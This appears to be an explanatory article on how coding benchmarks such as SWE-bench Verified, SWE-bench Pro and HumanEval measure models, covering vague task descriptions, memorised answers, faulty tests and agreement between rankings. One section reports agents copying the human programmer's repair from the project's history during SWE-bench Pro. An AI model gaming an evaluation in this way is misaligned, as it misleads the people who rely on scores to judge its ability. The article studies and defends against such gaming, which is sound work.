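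*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and told agents to question a simulated user before starting. All six models did significantly better than with the short description alone, but significantly worse than with the full one. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-description score after asking questions. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the drop caused by the shorter description it recovered. For example, a model that scored 60% with the full description, 40% with the short one and 50% after asking questions would reach 83% of its full-description score but recover only half of the drop.

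When asking was optional, most of the models could not reliably tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 4 made the right choice 89% of the time when strongly encouraged to ask, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything. Changing the agent's design can improve how models handle missing information. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) gave four models a vague first request and someone to question. The models averaged 32.9% with a standard agent, which rarely asked for information, and 46.9% with one that kept a list of the information it still needed. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on shortened tasks from 61.2% to 69.4% by separating the search for missing information from the coding.

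Newer models also have trouble with incomplete requests. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks based on paid software jobs on Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client and then wrote a new program without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, passing all the tests on 67% of the tasks. In a separate run, it scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, so it had understood most of the requirements before it began. Models that understood more also tended to pass more tasks, although stronger models may simply be better at both.

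Agents do not always use the information they are given. In *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user started with a vague request, inspected the agent's work and revealed the remaining requirements one at a time. On the same 75 tasks with the same tests, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 50.7% with full instructions to 26.7%, and GPT-5.5 from 48.0% to 24.7%. Of the causes of failure that the researchers identified, about a third were forgotten requirements, another third were technical mistakes, and only about 12% were necessary requirements that the simulated user never revealed.

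## Audits for memorised answers and faulty tests

A model can gain points without programming well if it memorised the answer to a task during training or if the hidden tests accept bad code. It can also lose points if the tests reject good code. If these problems are more common in one benchmark than in another, the model's scores can differ even when it handles both sets of tasks equally well.

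### How memorised answers raise a score

Contamination can affect both textbook and real-world tasks, because AI developers train models on much of the public web, which includes students' solutions to exercises as well as open-source fixes and the discussions that led to them. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because all its tasks come from popular public projects. Brand and Denain (2025) found in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that half of the benchmark's issues date from 2020 or earlier and that nearly half come from Django.

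The effect on a score depends on whether the model would have solved the memorised tasks anyway:

gain = c × (m − u)

Here c is the share of tasks whose answers the model has memorised, m is its pass rate on those tasks, and u is the pass rate it would have had on them without memorisation. Suppose a model has memorised 30% of the tasks and passes 95% of these. Contamination adds 4.5 percentage points to its score if it would have passed 80% of them without memorisation, and 22.5 points if it would have passed only 20%.

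Researchers can't observe u directly, because nobody has a copy of the model that is identical except that it hasn't seen the answers, so they rely on indirect comparisons. Ganhotra cites one by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who in 2024 sorted HumanEval and MBPP tasks by how closely they resembled a model's training data. Performance differed by 32–62.5% between the most and least similar tasks. Contamination probably doesn't explain all of this difference. Simple, standard functions appear in more public code than unusual ones, so the tasks most similar to the training data are likely to be the easiest as well.

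Comparisons of older and newer code from real projects have not shown the same advantage. In RealClassEval, models did no better on classes from before their training data ended than on later ones. Brand and Denain mention that a model did better on the newer issues in SWE-bench Multimodal, but they add that the sample was small and that the newer issues may have been easier.

### Questioning models about SWE-bench Verified

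OpenAI came to suspect contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its researchers considered almost impossible. They then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's description, reference solution and tests, and had 15 turns to try to get the other model to repeat details that GPT-5 had not given it. Another model rated how much each reply revealed. Replies rated "strong" were checked again to confirm that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

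All three models recalled the repair or the exact wording of the issue for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 was given the task's ID and a fragment of the Django issue about logging in without a username. It reproduced the condition that the programmer had added, including a check for a missing password, which the fragment does not mention. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the code of Astropy, an astronomy library. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the repair.

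This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers in training, but only weak evidence of how much this raised their scores. OpenAI published examples rather than a count of the tasks each model could reproduce. A model that reproduces a repair after persistent questioning may not do so while working on the task. The repairs in the examples are short, and a strong model could probably have written some of them without having seen them. OpenAI says models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, but it gives no figures.

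In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam used a simpler check. They showed models the text of an issue, without the repository, and asked which file contained the bug. The models named the right file for up to 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but for at most 53% of tasks from repositories outside SWE-bench. The difference suggests that the models had learned the benchmark's projects unusually well. However, a model can learn where Django keeps its login code without memorising a repair. That knowledge would also help a programmer who works on Django, but not one who works on a company's private code.

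AI companies have since acknowledged the problem in their announcements. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it included a note about memorisation beside the model's score on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement two months earlier. Anthropic included a similar note about several benchmarks in the SWE-bench family when it launched Claude Opus 4.7.

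### Public and private code

Scale AI, which provides evaluation services to AI companies, designed SWE-bench Pro to reduce contamination. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software based on the code to share that software on the same terms. Scale expects these licences to discourage AI companies from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups.

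A licence can deter a company from using public code but can't prevent it. When OpenAI applied its questioning method to SWE-bench Pro, it still found some contamination, though the cases were rarer and less serious. No model reproduced a complete reference solution word for word.

Comparing scores on the public and private tasks is another way to look for contamination. In Scale's early results, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Memorisation could explain the lower private scores, but so could harder tasks or less orderly code in the startups' projects.

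Later comparisons of public and private scores can mislead when the scores come from different runs. Morph, which sells access to coding models, lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, but much of this gap of almost 27 points probably comes from different test conditions. The private score matches Scale's early results, while the public score comes from a newer run. According to Scale's leaderboard notes, some runs had a limit of 50 turns and others 250. Four newer models used the same agent software on both sets and scored between 4.8 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 15.7 points (GPT-5.4) lower on the private tasks.

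### Copying a repair from the project's history

An agent can find an answer during the test without having memorised it. SWE-bench Pro gave agents each repository with its full history, which included the human programmer's later repair. An agent could search this history for the repair and copy it.

Datacurve, the startup behind the DeepSWE benchmark, looked for such copying in a sample of attempts at SWE-bench Pro. It found copying in more than 12% of the attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and by Opus 4.7, VentureBeat reported in May 2026. Copied repairs accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The rate was around 1% for Google's Gemini models, and Datacurve found no cases for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Copying can therefore change how models rank as well as raise their scores. It probably raised the Claude scores by less than the share of copied passes, because the models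 might have solved some of those tasks without it.

Morph cites an earlier report by a user of mini-swe-agent, a simple program for running coding agents. The user tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks and found the same behaviour in 21% of them. Looking through a project's history is good practice in ordinary work, but the history won't contain the fix for a new bug.

Testers can prevent most of this. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes two precautions: deleting all history from after the issue's date and blocking internet access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models and coding agents, instead replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in June 2026. In its combined ranking, OpenAI's agent Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 points to 76 and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which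 had 73. This change in scores does not measure the effect of copying, because DeepSWE's tasks are also larger and have different tests.

### Tests that accept wrong code

Weak tests can raise a score without any memorising or copying. In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues checked whether HumanEval had enough tests. They built EvalPlus, which generates extra test inputs, and used it to create HumanEval+, a version with many more tests.

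One task asks for the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order and without duplicates. ChatGPT's code sorted the elements and then removed duplicates with an operation that does not preserve order. HumanEval's tests included only cases where the result happened to be in the right order, so the code passed them, but it failed the new tests.

The extra tests lowered the scores of the models that Liu and colleagues tested by as much as 28.9% of their original value. Two open models that had scored below ChatGPT on HumanEval scored above it on HumanEval+. Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, so even short tasks written specially for a benchmark can contain errors.

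### Tests that reject correct code

To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI re-examined 138 of these, which its model o3 had not consistently solved over 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

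The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation that the task description did not mention. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. The remaining seven had other faults.

A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, shows how a test can be too strict. One of Pylint's tools draws diagrams of a program's classes. According to the issue, this tool ignores type hints, which specify the kind of value a variable should hold, and the diagrams should show them. The programmer who fixed the issue added a helper function called get_annotation, which the project's test file loads by name in one of its opening lines.

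A model could make the diagrams display type hints correctly without creating a function of that name. Python would then stop with an error while loading the test file, before running any tests. The model would fail the task even though its code did everything the issue asked for.

The second type of fault appears in a task from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function nthroot_mod finds numbers that leave a given remainder when raised to a power and divided by another number. The issue reports that the function misses zero in some cases. For example, zero to the fifth power and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17, so zero is a valid fifth root of 17 × 17 in this sense. A model that read the issue would make the function include zero.

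However, the original pull request fixed three issues, and the task's description covers only this one. The pull request also made the function work with composite moduli, meaning divisors that are not prime. The tests cover all three issues, and OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Unfair tests also make memorised information more valuable. In one Django task, the tests require a new option called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 noted that this option might have been added around Django 4.1, and included it. A model with equal programming skill but no memory of Django's release notes would have had little reason to include it.

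### From 138 difficult tasks to the whole benchmark

The 59.4% figure does not apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for their difficulty, and unfair tests make a task hard to pass. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. The other 362 tasks may also have some faults, particularly weak tests. These make tasks easier to pass, so an audit of difficult tasks would seldom include them.

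Brand and Denain had given a lower overall estimate of 5–10% in 2025. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboard had solved, inspected 40 of them, and judged 14 to be invalid. If the same rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. Including tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved raised this to 10%.

Part of the difference comes from the number of tasks examined, as OpenAI checked 138 and Brand and Denain checked 40. OpenAI also judged a much higher share faulty (59.4% against 35%), although Brand and Denain describe their standard as strict. OpenAI's engineers reviewed the tasks more thoroughly and may have found faults that are easy to miss, or they may have been less willing to expect a model to guess a project's conventions.

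If the 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could pass at most 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%. Morph lists a company-reported score of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 475 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the tasks that OpenAI considers faulty. OpenAI describes these tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a strong model could have inferred some unstated requirements from the surrounding code. Memorisation is another likely explanation, and the score alone is not enough to separate the two.

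Researchers also disagree about what counts as a fault. Some issues include a suggested fix, and critics of SWE-bench say this leaks the solution. Brand and Denain reply that real bug reports often include suggested fixes and that many projects ask for them. Such suggestions make tasks easier, but an agent working for the project's maintainers would have the same help.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

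In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July.

Scale had tried to prevent the older benchmark's faults. Its staff rewrote the descriptions, added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, specified the names the new code should use. They also checked that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results.

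OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. In the audit, an automatic filter checked each task's instructions, tests and previous attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Coding agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

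The true figure could be higher, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. It could also be lower if the engineers were too strict. They formed their own views first but could then consult the automatic analysis, which may have influenced their final judgements.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types: tests that were too strict, descriptions that omitted requirements, tests that checked too little, and misleading descriptions. The Decoder reported one example from the Open Library project, in which the task description specified a single space but the hidden test required two. Morph describes a task from Navidrome, a music server, whose instructions require a function to return an empty value. The test instead requires a value with the ID "1", and the reference solution passes because it does not follow the instructions.

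These two examples show that adding detail to a description does not always make a task fairer. A model can still guess an omitted requirement correctly, but it loses marks if it follows a wrong one.

### How many passes came from broken tasks

OpenAI reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include at least 10.3 points from broken tasks. In general,

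least contribution from broken tasks = score + share broken − 100%

when the result is above zero. The table applies this to both of OpenAI's counts and to its overall estimate. It also includes the 89.9% that Morph lists for Claude Opus 5.5, another company-reported score.

| Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Fewest broken tasks passed at 80.3% | Fewest broken tasks passed at 89.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
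| 200 (agents and a researcher) | 531 | 56 (7.7 points) | 126 (17.2 points) |
| 219 (about 30%) | 512 | 75 (10.3 points) | 145 (19.8 points) |
| 249 (engineers) | 482 | 105 (14.4 points) | 175 (23.9 points) |

These are minimum figures, because a model that failed any sound tasks must have passed more broken ones than these figures show. By OpenAI's overall estimate, Claude Opus 5.5 passed at least 145 of 219 broken tasks, or about two thirds.

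A model can pass a broken task without cheating. Tests that check too little are easy to pass, and the engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. But even if the model that scored 80.3% passed all 69, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with other main faults, by the engineers' count. It might have inferred the missing details from nearby code, guessed them, remembered them or found them in the project's history.

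Broken tasks cannot account for the whole rise in scores. At the start, the best model passed 170 tasks, so it passed at most 33% of the 512 sound tasks. At the end, the best model passed 587 tasks, of which at most 219 were broken, so it passed at least 368 sound tasks, or 72%. The pass rate on sound tasks therefore more than doubled. Better programming may not be the only reason, because models can also memorise or copy the answers to sound tasks.

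An exact score on the sound tasks would be more useful than these limits. Other researchers cannot calculate one because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI has not published the list of tasks it considered broken.

### Checking the verdicts instead of the tasks

In May 2026, before OpenAI's second audit, Datacurve examined whether the tests had correctly passed or failed each attempt, rather than whether each task was fair. It took 30 random tasks from each of SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a language model to judge whether the resulting code solved the problem.

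On SWE-bench Pro, the judge disagreed with about a third of the verdicts. The tests had accepted wrong code in 8.5% of cases and rejected correct code in 24%. These two figures add up to about a third, so both appear to be shares of all attempts. The effect on a score is then

measured pass rate = share of correct code + share wrongly accepted − share wrongly rejected

If the judge was right, the tests understated the models' success on SWE-bench Pro by an average of 15.5 points.

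Errors of this size could create a large score gap on their own. Suppose a model writes correct code for 75% of both exercises and project tasks. If the exercise tests are weak and wrongly accept another 5% of its answers, but reject no correct ones, its measured pass rate on exercises will be 80%. If the project tests make the errors that Datacurve found, its pass rate there will be 59.5%. The model would appear 20.5 percentage points worse at project work, even though it performed equally well on both.

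The estimate of 15.5 points is uncertain because nobody knows how often the judge was wrong, and a language model might approve code that looks convincing but contains a subtle mistake. Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was promoting its own benchmark, for which it reported error rates of only 0.3% and 1.1%.

The sample also covered only 30 tasks. An unfair test can reject correct code from every model, so 900 attempts at those tasks provide much less information than attempts at 900 different tasks would. If errors always affected every attempt at a task, the 95% margin of error on the one-third figure would be about 17 percentage points.

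OpenAI estimated the share of broken tasks and Datacurve the share of wrong verdicts, and both got roughly a third. Tests on a broken task can still give the right verdict, for example when they reject code that is wrong. So if only 30% of tasks were broken and the tests were always right on the others, at most 30% of verdicts would be wrong, and probably far fewer. Datacurve's figure may be higher than this because its sample contained unusually many bad tasks, its judge was too lenient, or OpenAI missed some faults.

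### Scale's revised version

Scale released a second version of SWE-bench Pro on 22 September 2026, 11 weeks after OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark. According to Morph, the new version has 642 public tasks instead of 731. Agents now work without internet access, and final grading uses a fresh copy of the project, which should reduce opportunities for cheating.

The new version has 89 fewer tasks, but OpenAI considered 200 to 249 broken. Unless Scale replaced some tasks entirely, at least 111 of the tasks on OpenAI's shorter list remain. Scale may have repaired them, or it may disagree that they were broken.

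Scale reports that the reference solutions pass the tests for all 642 tasks. This confirms that the software runs and that each task has at least one passing answer, but it does not show that the tests are fair. The reference solutions also pass for the Pylint and SymPy tasks, whose tests are faulty. To find tests that reject correct solutions, someone has to write a different correct solution and see whether the tests accept it.

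### Why project tasks are prone to unfair tests

The faults do not all affect scores in the same direction.

| Fault | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The model memorised the answer | Raises it |
| The project's history contains the repair | Raises it if the agent looks there |
| The tests check too little | Raises it |
| The tests require an unstated name or behaviour | Lowers it, unless the model remembers or guesses the detail |
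| The description contradicts the tests | Lowers it |
| The grading software stops before slow tests finish | Lowers it |

In one set-up, the grading software gave the tests only 60 seconds to finish. If they took longer, it recorded the task as unsolved without displaying an error. Morph found this last fault in a report on Scale's public code repository.

Strict tests are a particular risk in tasks from real projects because programmers write them to check that their own change works as intended. A programmer who submits a pull request already knows how the new code works and has no reason to allow for a different solution, since nobody else will submit one. If the new code contains a helper function, it is often sensible to test that function directly.

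Programmers also have information that a benchmark may remove. Maintainers and contributors discuss a change and may agree on a name or an extra feature that wasn't in the original issue. One pull request may also resolve several issues, as in the SymPy task. When a benchmark pairs the original issue with the final tests, the model has to meet requirements that people agreed on after the issue was written.

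Exercises are less prone to overly strict tests because their specifications are usually more complete. HumanEval's tests also check only what a function returns, so a model can use any method that produces the right result. Its main weakness was having too few tests, which raises scores. Comparing it with a benchmark whose tests are too strict therefore exaggerates how much worse models are at project work. Contamination complicates the comparison because it can raise scores on the two benchmarks by different amounts.

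OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write new tasks for testing models. DeepSWE does this with existing projects, and ProgramBench avoids many naming problems by testing only a program's behaviour. Both approaches can make tests fairer, but they also make the tasks less like ordinary requests.

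## Whether models that do better on exercises also do better on practical tasks

Someone choosing between two models may care more about which one is better than about how high each scores. Harder tasks or faulty tests can lower every model's score on practical work without changing the models' order. If exercises and practical tasks usually rank models in the same order, an inexpensive set of exercises is enough to choose a model, even if scores on the two kinds of task differ widely.

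### Measuring agreement between two rankings

The table gives invented scores for five models on exercises, with two possible sets of scores on practical tasks.

| Model | Exercises | Practical tasks, case 1 | Practical tasks, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 55% | 35% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 55% |
| C | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 40% | 45% |
| E | 75% | 35% | 40% |

In both cases, the average score is 40 points lower on practical tasks than on exercises. In case 1, every model's score drops by exactly 40 points, so the ranking stays the same. In case 2, the best model on exercises is the worst on practical tasks.

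Spearman's rank correlation measures this difference. With no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In case 1, every d is zero, so ρ is 1. In case 2, model A drops four places and the others each rise one, so Σd² is 16 + 4 = 20, and ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0.

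A high rank correlation across only a few models can be luck. Five models can finish in 120 different orders, and five of those orders have a correlation of at least 0.9 with any given ranking, so a random order would reach 0.9 about 4% of the time. Rank correlation also ignores the size of score differences, so two models that swap places after a one-point change count as much as two that swap after a 30-point change.

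Case 1 is an extreme version of the RealSWE result, in which shorter requests lowered every score, but six of the seven models kept their relative order. However, that experiment changed only the wording of the tasks, and the order is more likely to change when the tasks themselves are different.

### Signs of a common ability

The research group Epoch AI compared how models rank on pairs of benchmarks in coding, mathematics, reasoning and other areas. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same area and 0.68 for benchmarks in different areas. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as its rank on another coding benchmark does. Epoch AI included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common, so some of these correlations are based on little data.

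Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum captured about half the variation. All its weights were positive, including 0.29 for the exercises in Aider Polyglot and 0.23 for the repository issues in SWE-bench Verified. Models that do well on one therefore tend to do well on the other, although there could be many exceptions because the sum leaves out the other half of the variation. The analysis filled in many missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

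*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a stronger common factor in different data, where it accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

A common factor could have two causes, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability supports many tasks, so a model that improves at exercises should also improve at project work. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but AI companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The correlation would then not hold for a model whose developer had worked on only one. A second, weaker pattern in the data slightly supports the contingent explanation. Several Claude models were unusually good at tasks that require using tools over many steps but not at vision or advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus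 on coding agents.

Direct comparisons of short tasks with repository tasks are rarer. Shibaev and colleagues report scores on both for three open models that had no special training in resolving issues. Qwen3-32B scored 61.0% on the contest problems in LiveCodeBench and 23.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.2% and 7.0%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 15.2% and 1.8%. The models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, but with only three models this would happen by chance one time in six. When the task was to finish half-written functions from Django, Qwen3-32B came last, passing 43.5%, compared with 51.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 60.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

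Rankings can differ even between two kinds of repository work. In *XREPOTEST* (2026), models write tests for code in existing repositories. Among 12 models, those with higher SWE-bench Verified scores tended to have a higher test pass rate. But SWE-bench Verified scores had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with code success rate, another of the benchmark's measures. With 12 models, a correlation must reach about 0.59 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so this result does not show that the two abilities are unrelated.

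### Contest problems with dates

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that HumanEval rankings could mislead. The researchers collected 511 problems from three contest sites and labelled each with its contest date. This let them test a model only on problems published after its training data cutoff, or after its release if the developer had not disclosed the cutoff. They can also add problems from new contests that newer models have not seen.

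Some scores fell sharply on newer problems. A DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) solved about 60% of the problems published on the site LeetCode in May 2023 but almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. Its scores on problems from another site, AtCoder, were much steadier, so it had probably trained on LeetCode problems in particular.

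Jain and colleagues compared scores on HumanEval+ with scores on the easy LiveCodeBench problems published since September 2023. The correlation was 0.72, but the models fell into two groups. One group, mostly models from large companies and models without extra training on instructions, did about equally well on both benchmarks. The other, mostly open models with that training, did well only on HumanEval+. For example, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems.

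Two small open models scored higher than Claude 3 Sonnet on HumanEval+ but more than 20 points lower on the easy contest problems in LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench is harder than HumanEval+, and harder problems can separate models that look equal on easy ones, but difficulty alone is a poor explanation for a reversed ranking. Jain and colleagues suspect that developers had fitted the open models too closely to HumanEval-style tasks.

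These results show that models' ranking on HumanEval may not hold even on other short, self-contained problems. They are not direct evidence about practical work, because contest problems are also exercises.

### What programmers achieved and what they chose

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models with better benchmark scores helped people more. Its 243 participants, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. Each worked with one of seven models or with none. The model either suggested code as the participant typed or answered questions in a chat window, and its only information about the task was what the participant had typed.

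People without a model took an average of 400 seconds per task. Those with GPT-3.5 models were 78 seconds faster, those with CodeLlama 34B models 64 seconds faster, and those with GPT-4o 60 seconds faster. Those with the smaller CodeLlama 7B models were 10 seconds slower. Only the difference with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks completed. CodeLlama 7B, the weakest model on the benchmarks, was also the least helpful, but GPT-4o, the strongest, was not the most helpful.

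Benchmark gains also poorly predicted how much time people saved. The chat version of CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher than CodeLlama 7B on HumanEval, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster. Each group had only about 25 to 35 people, and the 95% range for the 8.3% figure runs from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. Both steps up in model quality may therefore have helped people equally.

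The type of task may also have mattered. With a model's help, people spent 26.3% less time on tasks that involved rearranging data, 17.1% less on tasks that involved changing existing code, and 11.4% more on algorithmic problems taken from HumanEval. Mozannar and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but if it is right, the models helped least on the kind of problem in the benchmark.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied programmers doing their own work. The researchers offered a free add-on for a popular code editor that showed two models' suggestions for the next piece of code, in random order. The programmer could accept either or ignore both. Over three months, 1,642 users made 11,604 choices among suggestions from ten models, and the researchers ranked the models by how often users preferred them.

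This ranking had almost no correlation with the models' ranks on three benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench (rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10). Its correlation with votes on coding questions in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, was 0.62.

These figures are uncertain because they come from only ten models. With so few, a true correlation of about 0.6 could produce an observed value near zero, and an observed correlation of 0.62 could be due to chance. Five of the ten models were also nearly tied in the users' choices, so their order was partly luck.

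The format of the task probably affected the ranking too. Most of the suggestions had to fit between existing code, while chat models normally write from beginning to end. Before the launch, Chi and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 56.1% of such test tasks with standard instructions and 73.0% with better ones. A model that was good at programming could therefore rank low because it handled the format badly.

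Copilot Arena shows that benchmark scores were a poor guide to which suggestions programmers preferred, but it did not measure which model helped them finish their work. The median user chose after seven seconds, usually too soon to know whether the code would work in the project. In the RealHumanEval study, people worked faster with CodeLlama 34B than with CodeLlama 7B, even though they accepted fewer of its suggestions (5% versus 9%).

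### Weak models and scores near the ceiling

The correlation between two benchmarks depends on which models researchers include. Golnari and colleagues tested nine models on calling library functions correctly and on continuing very short programs. The rank correlation between pass rates in these two categories is 0.88 for all nine models but only 0.30 for the best five. The correlation is higher for all nine because the other four, which include one with just 3 billion parameters, finish sixth to ninth in the same order in both categories.

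Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart also tends to make benchmarks correlate, because such models rank in a similar order on almost any test. One of its datasets covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025.

The correlation between two benchmarks can change direction depending on which models are included. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared a mathematics benchmark with one that tests reasoning about stories. The rank correlation was about 0.5 across 4,576 models and −0.64 within a selected group of 188. Larger models tended to do better on both benchmarks, which hid the opposite pattern within the group of 188.

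The range of models compared may explain part of the difference between LiveCodeBench and Copilot Arena. LiveCodeBench compared models ranging from 1.3 billion parameters to the strongest of the time, while Copilot Arena compared ten leading models. Someone choosing a model today also usually compares a few strong ones, so correlations from a narrow group are more relevant to that choice, though less precise.

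Another problem is that scores near 100% leave little room for a better model to score higher. According to *The Capability Frontier* (2026), the best single model scored 97.4% on the Python part of HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages, but only 35.8% on BigCodeBench. Two models with true pass rates of 97% and 98% on HumanEval's 164 tasks would fail about five and three tasks on average. If their failures were independent, the weaker model would tie with or beat the stronger one about a third of the time.

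Jain and colleagues found that DeepSeek's 33B model was 4.3 points behind GPT-4 Turbo on HumanEval+ and 16.2 points behind on LiveCodeBench, a gap that high scores on HumanEval+ had partly hidden. Scores can also reach the maximum on benchmarks made from real projects, and they are close to it on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Fable 5 has scored 95.0%. Very low scores hide differences too, as on ProgramBench in May 2026, when all nine models scored zero.

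### Training for one kind of task

In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft trained a model called phi-1 on material chosen to resemble a good textbook. Phi-1 did unusually well on exercises for its size. It had 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 15.5 billion for StarCoder, a leading open model of the time.

"Textbooks Are All You Need" describes how researchers chose the training data for phi-1, a coding model. They had GPT-4 rate a sample of public code by how useful it would be to a student learning the basics, then used the ratings to filter the rest. They considered much ordinary code unsuitable because it depended on other files or consisted of routine settings, both of which are common in real projects. They then added Python textbooks and about 880,000 short exercises, all written by GPT-3.5. The exercises had the same format as HumanEval's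 tasks, and training on them raised the model's HumanEval score from 29% to 50.6%.

To check whether phi-1 was repeating answers from its training, Gunasekar and colleagues split the HumanEval problems by whether their solutions closely resembled a training exercise.

| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|
| 71 that resembled a training exercise | 81.7% | 57.7% |
| 93 that did not | 26.9% | 29.0% |
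| All 164 | 50.6% | 41.5% |

All of phi-1's lead came from the problems that resembled its training exercises. But it had learned more than individual answers. When the researchers removed 42,500 of the most similar exercises and retrained it, phi-1 scored 50.6%. When they removed 354,000, it scored 45.1%, which was still higher than StarCoder's score.

phi-1's developers also had a separate team write 50 unusual problems in HumanEval's format, and GPT-4 graded the answers. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. On HumanEval, phi-1 had led by 17 points, though a higher score for StarCoder has also been published. The researchers took the similar ranking on the new problems as support for phi-1's HumanEval result. The rank correlation across the seven models they compared is about 0.94, but it does not show that phi-1 lost nearly all of its lead over StarCoder.

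Gunasekar and colleagues did not test phi-1 on repository tasks, but they report that it was weak on less common libraries and did much worse when a request contained grammatical mistakes. Both weaknesses would matter in practical work, so phi-1 would probably rank lower there than on HumanEval.

Training for practical tasks can be just as narrow. Shibaev and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with four versions that other developers had trained on records of agents resolving issues.

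| Version | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2% | 25.2% |
| Skywork-SWE | 38.0% | 27.3% |
| OpenHands LM 32B | 37.2% | 25.8% |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | 34.4% | 29.6% |
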